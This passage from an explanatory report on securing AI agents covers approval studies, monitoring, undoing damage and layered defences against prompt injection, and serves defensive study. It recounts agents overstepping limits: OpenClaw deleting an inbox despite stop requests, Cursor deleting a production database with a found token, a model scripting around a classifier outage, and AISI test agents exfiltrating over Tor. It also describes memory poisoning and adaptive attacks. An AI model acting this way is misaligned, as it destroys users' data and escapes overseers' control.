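To measure which requests people catch, researchers have to show them some that they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

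Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also submitted the commands to auto mode.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

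The sample is large enough to give a fairly precise estimate of the testers' rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. But Anthropic makes auto mode and published the result to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so they had much less reason to read the prompt than a programmer whose only copy of a database is on the machine.

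The commands may also have been easy for the classifier to catch. It compares actions with requests, and these commands were obviously dangerous and presumably had little to do with what the tester had asked for. By contrast, on the vague requests in AmPermBench, auto mode allowed 81% of out-of-scope actions.

The decline from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but it could have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest from the start.

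Even allowing for these doubts, people would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did to match auto mode when their own work was at stake. If Operator's users had been as inattentive as the testers, d would be 0.136, and its confirmations would have prevented only about 13% of mistakes. Real users probably did better, because a request to send a drafted email is easier to judge than a shell command.

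### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 might mean overwriting a scratch file, 7 deleting rows from a live database, and 10 causing irreversible harm to a whole company.

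Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions involved real work, which answers one objection to the tester study. But users chose their own mode, and someone about to change a live system might switch to manual approval because the work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. On the other hand, people often use auto mode for longer tasks, which offer more chances for something to go wrong.

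Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety system flags each kind. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. The share of all sessions with serious unrequested harm would then be

manual: 1% × 6.3% = 0.063%

auto mode: 3% × 2.4% = 0.072%

and manual approval would come out slightly ahead. These flagging rates are invented, and Anthropic does not publish the real ones. The comparison is reasonable support for the claim that auto mode is no worse than typical manual approval, but it can't show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

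### Approval in everyday tasks

Anthropic's evidence comes from coding. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry on a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. All participants saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, but they used one of three permission designs:

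| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews actions and asks about some | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

In the third design, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Yan recruited some of the third design's participants later, without random assignment, so this comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran under this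 design.

The 59.6% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the two figures measure different things. Yan's participants read clear descriptions in a session of about 11 minutes, and seven of their 18 actions were unrequested, so there were many to catch. Some approvals were probably sensible as well, since a user can read a request for an extra action and decide it's a good idea. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

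The second design tests whether people pay more attention when they get fewer requests. The model passed ten actions to the user, including all seven unrequested ones, and participants approved 46% of those seven. This was no better than the group that saw all 18 requests, which approved 40%. The session was too short to produce the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts, so fewer requests could still help over a full working day.

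### When to ask a person

Anthropic concludes that software should handle routine approvals. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, although it notes that its published data apply only to Claude Code. The case for this is good for users who would otherwise approve everything, but weaker for office work, where Yan's participants did slightly better when asked to approve every action than when a model chose what to ask them.

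A second view is that people should decide only about important actions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions and warns that requests users click through may create an "illusion of oversight". It adds that reviewing every output is impractical when many agents work in parallel. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that logs and later checks may be enough for low-risk navigation, while high-impact actions need a preview or explicit approval. The two views complement each other, since automating routine requests is one way to leave people only the important ones.

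Requiring human approval for important actions leaves open who decides which actions are important. Operator left that decision to its model, which failed to request approval in about 8% of the test cases. Microsoft considers leaving the decision to the model a critical design mistake, because a hostile prompt or an unclear instruction can lead the model to skip the review. It recommends that developers define the approval triggers in code and have the software that coordinates the agent enforce them, including during a task.

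An incident in February 2026 supports Microsoft's view. Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox (Fortune, 2026). In an explanation quoted by Willison, she said the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation, and the instruction was lost. She told the agent to stop several times over about three minutes, but it continued. If the email tool had required her approval for each deletion, the agent would still have needed that approval after the instruction was lost.

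Better instructions do not seem to be enough. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested prompts that told computer-use agents to look out for ambiguity and high-stakes steps and to pause for confirmation. The improvement was limited and inconsistent, and the agents often completed vague tasks by making unsupported assumptions.

Triggers in code cover only the cases somebody thought of in advance. It is easy to write one for a refund above fifty dollars or the deletion of any ticket, but much harder to write one for an ambiguous request or for an agent whose only tool is a click on the screen. A sensible compromise is to let the model ask for approval more often than the code requires, but not less often.

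Anthropic also advises matching the design to what the user can judge, so it prefers fixed limits for office workers. Yan's results suggest that a plain description can also help, at least when the user already understands what the action means.

### Two prompts for case B

Suppose the support company's code requires approval before the assistant deletes tickets. A bad prompt would look like this:

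```text
The assistant wants to run a command:

DELETE FROM tickets WHERE updated_at < '2025-12-05';

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

The employee may not be able to understand the command. Even a programmer could not tell from it how many tickets it covers, whether any are still in use, or whether a backup exists. Hastily clicking "always allow" would also grant a standing permission.

A better prompt describes the effect:

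```text
Permanently delete 4,312 tickets?

38 of them are still open.
You cannot undo this.

You asked: "clear out the old tickets"

[Archive instead]   [Show the 38 open tickets]
[Delete permanently]   [Cancel]
```

The prompt shows the number of open tickets near the top because that fact is the most likely to change the employee's mind. It also shows that the deletion is permanent. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action, because people consider this as well as the type of action. The first button lets the employee do what they probably meant in a way that can be reversed.

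The harness should get the numbers from the database and write the approval prompt from a fixed template. If the assistant wrote the prompt, it could repeat its mistake and describe all the tickets as settled, or include a reassuring description from a hostile email.

A refusal also needs to cover more than one command. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way to complete a task after a denial. If the employee clicks "cancel", the assistant might try deleting the tickets in small batches or through a different tool. The software should block every way of deleting those tickets until the employee approves the deletion.

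## Monitoring, stopping and undoing

Suppose the employee clicks "Delete permanently" without reading the prompt, or a hostile email gets past every check. The company can still limit the harm after the assistant has acted:

1. The harness records the request, each tool call, any approval and the effect.
2. Software searches these records for suspicious patterns, within one session and across many.
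3. The software raises an alert, and someone decides whether it is serious.
4. Staff halt the agent and revoke its credentials.
5. Staff restore whatever the agent changed.

### What to record

Ordinary security software records that a program started, a file changed or a computer tried to open a network connection. In describing how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI points out that these records don't show why the agent acted or what the user wanted. Codex can therefore export its own log of users' prompts, decisions to approve or deny tool calls, the results of those calls, connector use, and the network connections the sandbox allowed or blocked.

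When the security software on an OpenAI employee's computer flags something unusual that Codex did, an AI triage agent reviews the original request, tool calls and results, approvals and any blocked connections in the Codex log. The security team then uses its analysis to distinguish expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from events that need escalation. If Codex uploaded a file to an unfamiliar server, for example, the log would show whether the user had asked for that. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the sandbox blocks or interrupts work, which helps it adjust the limits.

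OpenAI does not say how many real problems this process catches. The triage agent is also vulnerable because the tool results it reads may contain the attack. A hostile email could include a line meant for whichever model later investigates the incident. Anthropic concluded from its Slack discussion of the phishing prompt that investigation tools are open to attack.

The support assistant's log should also hold the old value of every record the assistant changes. If the assistant wrongly edits 40 tickets on a day when staff edit 2,000, the company can reverse those 40 and keep the rest of the day's work. But such a log contains a lot of customers' private data, so it needs as much protection as the database. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring among the unsolved problems of agent security.

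### Why a successful attack looks ordinary

A basic log of case A might look like this:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Employee asks the assistant to deal with new mail | Session starts |
| 10:02:09 | Assistant opens the newest email | Allowed |
| 10:02:15 | Assistant looks up all customers | Allowed, 100,000 records |
| 10:02:31 | Assistant sends an email with an attachment | Allowed, delivered |

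Every call succeeds because the permission check only compares the assistant's identity with the list of tools it may use, and that list includes customer lookup and email. The attack changed the assistant's reason for making these calls, which this log does not record.

Anthropic argues that this leaves no signal to find afterwards. It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this causes some delay and misses some attacks. The argument holds for a log like the one above, but seems too pessimistic for a log that also keeps the text of the email and the recipient's address. Although the attacker would already have the customer list, an investigator with that log could see that the assistant sent it out 22 seconds after opening a stranger's request for it.

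### Patterns across sessions

*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, a system that automatically looks for connections between events that could reveal an attack. In the paper's example, a hostile email leads one agent to fetch employees' addresses from a staff database and another to send messages through Gmail. Each agent's action looks legitimate until it is connected to the email.

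AScope collects the agents' own logs and the operating system's records of programs, files and network connections. It matches the two by time and joins related events into chains. Each event eᵢ gets a risk score w(eᵢ), which is higher if the event involves sensitive data, a critical operation or an untrusted destination. The score of a chain that ends at time tₘ is

Σ γ^(tₘ − tᵢ) · w(eᵢ),

where tᵢ is the time of each event and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older events count for less. A language model then examines the highest-scoring chains. It checks whether the agents departed from the user's request, sent sensitive data to an untrusted destination or gained privileges without permission.

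The researchers tested AScope on ten scenarios of their own and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. AScope scored 85.3% on individual points in a chain, such as a file or program, but only 66.7% on whole attack paths. If the two shares were equal, a score of 66.7% would mean AScope missed a third of the paths and a third of its alerts were false. In ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of its alerts.

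Discounting older events also helps a patient attacker, who could get an agent to copy the customer list on Monday and send it on Tuesday. If γ were 0.9 per hour, an event from 24 hours earlier would keep only about 8% of its weight.

Some patterns appear only across many sessions. One refund for a missing parcel is routine, but 300 refunds in a day for almost identically worded complaints suggest that someone has found a false claim that gets refunds. Reviewing sessions one at a time could also easily miss the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another on the package mirror. The Frontier Model Forum warns that monitoring designed around actions started by humans may not be enough for long tasks involving several agents. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

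### What a virtual machine hides

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. This software runs on the computer's main operating system, while Claude Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine with its own operating system. The security software therefore detects the virtual machine as a single program and cannot inspect what happens inside it, so an agent could run commands there without the company's security team seeing them.

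Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Running the agent in a virtual machine limits the damage it can do, but the company using Cowork sees less of its activity. This seems a good trade when the agent can reach only one shared folder. It is a worse one when the user has connected email or a customer database, because the virtual machine does not limit what the agent does through those services. The company can at least log the requests that reach them.

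### How delay adds to the damage

If an agent does harm at a steady rate r, the damage before it stops is

r × (time to detect + time to stop).

Suppose the support assistant is leaking ten customer records a minute. If the alert comes after five minutes and staff need another ten to stop the assistant, 150 records will leak. Halving either the rate or the total delay would halve that number, so a rate limit on the lookup tool also allows more time to detect and stop a leak before it reaches a given size.

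In July 2026, agents being tested at AISI acted against real people and organisations, and the institute took much longer to detect the activity than to stop it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the activity to between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

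The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the test. AISI believes real-time monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute has since added this monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of it ending and sends suspicious cases to people. The review comes too late to stop the session, but it can lead staff to revoke a stolen password or prevent a repeat. OpenAI hopes reviews will eventually be fast enough to check actions before they run.

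### The agent that kept deleting email

A stop control should work even if the model ignores the user. OpenClaw's did not in February 2026, when the agent lost Summer Yue's instruction to confirm before acting and began deleting her email.

Yue was away from the Mac mini, the computer running the agent, and sent the agent chat messages ordering it to stop. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as saying that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to Tom's Hardware, she ended the agent's processes by hand there.

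PC Gamer reports that OpenClaw apparently does have a stop command, the word "stop" on its own. Yue's screenshots show her trying "do not do that" and several phrases containing "stop", but never just "stop". If the report is right, the software treated her messages as ordinary input for the model because they did not match the command. A user watching her inbox disappear should not have to guess the right wording. The evidence comes from Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer acknowledges that the incident may not be genuine.

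The agent had neither an enforced approval step nor a stop control that Yue could use from her phone. A button in the app that ended the agent's processes, or a separate mailbox credential that she could revoke from her phone, would have limited the loss to the messages already deleted. A mail tool that could only move messages to the trash would have let her recover those.

Halting an agent does not revoke its credentials, so an attacker who has copied the support assistant's token can keep using it after staff halt the assistant. If staff revoke only the token, the assistant can keep working with any other credentials it has. Revocation can also take time, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked.

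Permissions that expire when a task ends leave less to revoke in an emergency, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they are inconvenient for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day.

### What can be undone

A company can usually restore its own records if it has a backup, but it cannot take back information that someone outside has received.

| Harm | Can the company undo it? | What this requires |
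|---|---|---|
| Agent edits a file under version control | Yes | An earlier saved version |
| Agent archives a ticket | Yes | Someone who notices |
| Agent deletes a database | Mostly | A backup the agent could not delete; later changes are lost |
| Agent pays a wrong refund | Sometimes | The recipient or the bank returns the money |
| Agent leaks a password | Partly | A new password, which stops further use but not earlier misuse |
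| Agent sends out the customer list | No | The company can only warn its customers |

Version control can restore a file only to its last saved version, so an agent can still destroy an afternoon's unsaved work. Backups have the same limit. If the support company backs up its tickets every night, a deletion late in the day could erase nearly a day's new tickets.

Another protection is soft deletion, in which the software hides deleted data for a fixed period before erasing it. This works only if someone notices the deletion before the period ends. With a 48-hour period, data that an agent deletes on Friday evening is gone for good by Sunday evening, before the staff return on Monday. In case B, the company might not notice that a ticket is missing until a customer writes again weeks later, so it would need a much longer period.

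### The agent that deleted a database

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor deleted PocketOS's production database too quickly for an alert to help. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. To get past the mismatch, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

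The agent used a long-lived token it had found on a developer's machine. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab admits that its design did not make the right choice obvious. Revoking only the credentials PocketOS had given the agent would not have helped, because this token was not one of them.

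Volumes deleted through Railway's website could already be recovered for 48 hours. The agent instead used an older part of Railway's API, the interface for other software, which deleted the volume immediately. The backups seemed to be gone too. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, said they were on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab says that the command made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters.

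PocketOS therefore lacked two layers: a hard limit on what the token could do and a way to undo a deletion made through the API. A token restricted to the test environment should have prevented the deletion, and a delay before erasure would have let PocketOS reverse it. Crane also wants a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as by text message. That could have helped if the recipient had read it carefully.

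Leib describes 30 hours of chaos at PocketOS, although Railway restored the data within about 30 minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane. By then, PocketOS had started rebuilding its records by hand. PocketOS might have avoided much of the disruption if it had known that another copy existed and whom to ask for it.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also stay recoverable for 48 hours. Railway now also delays deleting backups. Abdelwahab writes that the problem can't happen again, but this is true only if the customer notices the deletion within two days. He also observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse while trying to fix it. This is a good reason to stop the agent before restoring anything.

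### Instructions that return from memory

Restoring a database does not remove a harmful instruction from the agent's memory. In a memory poisoning attack, an outsider gets the agent to save false information or an instruction that will influence its later work. Suppose an outsider emails the support assistant on Monday, telling it to remember that a certain firm is the company's auditor and may receive customer data. The assistant saves this as a note. On Thursday, the harness loads the note at the start of the session. The supposed auditor asks for the customer list, and the assistant sends it.

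Thursday's log would contain an email that looks like an ordinary business request and a note from the assistant's memory that supports the request. To find the cause, an investigator would have to trace the note back to Monday's email.

Attackers can leave such instructions in more places than a feature labelled "memory". Anthropic lists project instruction files, shared folders and the files where scheduled agents record their progress. An agent loads the planted text each time it starts, so stopping and restarting it does not end the attack. Anthropic expects developers will increasingly need classifiers that check this material at the start of a session.

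Companies have already tried to plant such instructions for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. Clicking one of these buttons opens an AI assistant with a prompt that tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft's count doesn't measure how often the prompts worked.

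The support company could save the source and date of every note. Staff who discovered the false auditor could then delete the note from Monday's email and any later notes that relied on it. Without those details, they might have to restore the whole memory to an earlier date and lose the useful notes saved since then.

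## How much protection the layers give together

A company with all these layers in place still needs to know how much risk is left. This depends on how often each layer fails and whether the layers tend to fail together.

### When failure rates multiply

Suppose an attack has to get past three layers, which miss it with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If the layers fail independently, the chance that the attack succeeds is

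P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

If their misses are independent, three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 0.1%. A single layer would need a miss rate one hundredth of theirs to do as well.

The chance that a threat gets through is the product of the failure rates of only the layers that can catch it. If a support assistant has a scanner for incoming text, an action classifier and a limit on who can receive its emails, each might independently fail 10% of the time. A hostile email that tries to make the assistant send a message to an attacker has to get past all three, so the risk is 0.1%. If the assistant wrongly deletes something without being prompted by hostile text, only the classifier can stop it, so the risk is 10%.

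*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* divides an agent into seven parts, from the underlying model to governance, and argues that a control on one part cannot detect an attack confined to another. It sorts 116 papers by the part they concern and by how quickly the attack develops. Seven of the 28 combinations of part and speed have no published defence, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. One person did the sorting, and the search missed most unpublished industry defences, so the count is rough. Many real attacks cross from one part to another. A poisoned memory, for example, usually has to cause a tool call before it does harm, and an action classifier may catch that call.

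### Common-cause failure

In the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason popularized in the study of accidents, each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it. A hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives the chance of this only if the holes are in unrelated places. In a common-cause failure, a single fault makes a hole in the same place in every slice.

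If c is the chance of a common cause that defeats all three layers, the total risk is

P = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

With c = 2% and three layers that each miss 10%, this gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the risk without the common cause. A fourth layer that also misses 10% would lower the risk only to 2.01%, while halving c would lower it to 1.1%. Once a system has a few reasonable layers, its designers gain more by finding what the layers share than by adding another.

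In Anthropic's phishing exercise, deceiving one employee defeated both the model's training and the classifiers around it, because both judge actions against what the user wants. An outage can also make layers fail together. When auto mode's classifier went down during internal use, a near-final version of Claude Fable 5.1 wrote and saved a script for running commands in future outages, according to Anthropic's system card for that model.

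Layers can also be partly dependent, with no single event that defeats them all. For two layers, the chance that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each layer misses 10%, both miss 1% of attacks when ρ is 0 and 3.7% when ρ is 0.3. When ρ is 1, both miss the full 10%, and the second layer adds nothing.

### Likelihood times damage

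Expected harm is the chance of a failure, P, multiplied by the damage it does, D, and containment works by reducing D. But a limit on damage may have a flaw of its own. If it fails with probability q, and d is the damage when it holds, then

expected harm = P × [(1 − q) × d + q × D].

Suppose the support assistant has the 2.1% risk from the common-cause example, and the company limits it to 1,000 of the 100,000 customer records it could otherwise reach. If the limit always held, the expected loss would be 21 records. If the limit fails 1% of the time (q = 1%), the expected loss is about 42 records, and half of that comes from the cases in which the limit fails. Testing the limit properly may therefore do more good than adding another classifier.

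Expected loss can be low even when the largest possible loss is one the company could not survive, so the largest possible loss needs separate attention. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to ship Claude Mythos Preview because of the damage it could do, although the model had an excellent record of resisting prompt injection.

### Two checks on the same 1,053 commands

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers is a rare chance to test the assumption that layers fail independently, because auto mode and the testers judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published the totals, the number of commands that only auto mode caught, and the number that only the testers caught. Subtraction gives the number that both caught and the number that both missed.

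| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the misses were independent, the number of commands that both missed would be about

116 × 910 / 1,053 ≈ 100.

The actual number was 110. That is only about ten more than independence would predict, but it means people caught just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of about 16. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5.2% of those it allowed. If the trials were independent of one another, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The gap is probably because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and classifiers.

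How much a layer helps depends heavily on which layers are already there. Adding human approval to auto mode would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. For a company that relied on people alone, adding auto mode would have lowered it from 86.4% to 10.4%.

The protection from this combination is estimated from the published counts. Nobody deployed the combination, and the testers did not know what auto mode had decided. A person who had to confirm every action that auto mode allowed would see nearly as many prompts as before, and might read them less carefully, knowing that a classifier had already approved each one.

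### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, made the most direct comparison of how agents handle prompt injection with and without an added check. It tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex publicly available on 17 July 2026. Its 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, each contained an indirect prompt injection. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

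Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. It gave both agents the same simple browser tools, so the test left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. The Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum.

| Agent | Attack success rate without the added check | Attack success rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (Full Access) | 5.83% (Auto-review) |
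| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average (permission checks off) | 0 of 720 for each model (auto mode) |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates correspond to 137 successful attacks without the reviewer and 42 with it, a reduction of 69%. The reviewer may not account for the whole reduction, because Full Access mode also removes Codex's sandbox.

The Claude result shows less about auto mode than it seems to. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. There were almost no successful attacks left for auto mode to stop, so the test mainly shows that the models resisted these attacks without it. GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer did worse than the Claude models did without a check.

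Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test, and it is unclear how this affects the comparison. Attacks developed on one Claude model might work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6, which would make the Claude result more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7. Nobody adjusted the attacks to get past auto mode or Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the results could be different with that version.

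### What zero out of 720 can show

Zero successes in n independent attempts are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 720 attempts, this is about 0.4%. But each scenario ran ten times. If all ten attempts on a scenario succeed or fail together, the test has only 72 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

A later browser test suggests that successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios. Anthropic attacked Claude Fable 5.1, without added safeguards, ten times in each of 110 scenarios. The 29 successful attacks fell in ten scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, the successes would have spread over about 26 scenarios. The right limit for the Trajectory Labs result therefore probably lies between 0.4% and 4%, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test.

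The system card for Claude Opus 5 contains better evidence that auto mode adds protection, because it includes models that were easier to attack. Anthropic ran 129 browser scenarios ten times each in Claude Cowork. The results below are for models that reasoned before acting.

| Model | Attack success rate without safeguards | Attack success rate with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
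| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the number of successful attacks from roughly 406 to one. The two columns differ only in the safeguards, so this is strong evidence that the safeguards work against these attacks.

Anthropic writes that auto mode's two parts, the probe that scans incoming text and the classifier that checks outgoing actions, "fail independently". The browser results give no separate rate for each part, so they do not test this claim. One trick is less likely to get past both parts because they act at different points, but their failures can still be correlated. For example, an email that reads like an ordinary business request could get past the probe and lead to an action ordinary enough to get past the classifier too.

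### When the attacker adapts

Adaptive attackers have defeated many defences that looked strong on fixed tests. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reports that Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate against auto mode weeks after the Trajectory Labs result, though with a different kind of attack.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 shows how much a result can depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The tests measured the models with and without the probes that scan tool results, but did not include the action classifier.

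| Model | Original attacker, no probes | Original attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because it practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers rarely know so much about their target. Even so, an estimate of Opus 5's risk based on the original attacker would have been wrong by a factor of more than 30.

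The probes stopped about 80% of the stronger attacker's successes against Opus 5 but only 19% of those against Sonnet 5. If the probes failed independently of the model, the two shares should be about the same. The attacks that work on Sonnet 5 may also be the ones the probes miss, or the models may respond differently to the warnings the probes add. A developer therefore cannot assume that a layer's miss rate measured with one model will hold for another.

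A lower success rate per attempt may not help against a persistent attacker. With the probes on, the stronger attacker still beat Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen, where safeguards lowered the chance of a breach within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat.

Monitoring can limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and with probability a it instead sets off an alarm that shuts the attacker out. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

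s / (s + a).

With s = 1% and no alarm, the attacker eventually succeeds. An alarm with a = 1% lowers the attacker's chance of success to 50%, and one with a = 9% lowers it to 10%. The estimate assumes that the attacker cannot return under another name, but that is easy to do by email.

### Safeguards that get in each other's way

Adding a layer can make another one weaker. Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier that looks for dangerous requests about hacking. When it flags one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to requests meant for Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in that test, or on the 2,826 it answered in the test with the stronger attacker.

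A safeguard against one danger had therefore passed most of the work to a model that was easier to hijack. The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the models, because the classifier did not choose requests at random and could have diverted those with the most effective attacks. But Opus 5 shows a similar pattern. The original attacker's success rate against it rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, when the results first included answers from the older model. Sonnet 5, which had no such fallbacks in this test, stayed at about 0.3%.

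The fallback did no measurable harm on another Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks rarely succeeded against either model and success rates were about the same. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

Willison describes another conflict between safeguards in Rehberger's tests of auto mode. In a few runs, Claude detected a problem and tried to stop the malicious program. Auto mode had allowed the program to start but blocked Claude's command to end it. A company that adds a check needs to test whether it also prevents the agent or staff from limiting the damage.

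### Finding out which layer did the work

A single attack success rate does not show which layer stopped the attacks that failed. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, records the traffic between the agent and its model, and then sorts each attack into one of four outcomes:

- the model does not carry out the malicious instruction;
- the model starts to carry it out but stops by itself;
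- the model carries it out, but other software blocks the effect;
- the attack succeeds.

An agent's overall attack success rate does not show how well it is protected if one layer fails. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed against each of two agents. Agent X's model refuses 90% of attacks, and other software blocks another 5%. Agent Y's model refuses 15%, and other software blocks another 80%. Now suppose an attacker finds wording that the model always obeys. Agent X's software still blocks half of the attacks that reach it, so the success rate rises to 50%. Agent Y's software still blocks 80 out of every 85, so the rate rises only to about 6%.

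Han applied the method to 1,000 cases across three agent programs and five models, and found that labelling untrusted content made the models much better at recognising attacks. The cases do not measure how often real agents fail, because Han designed the attacks to produce a mix of all four outcomes.

### Experiments that add or remove layers

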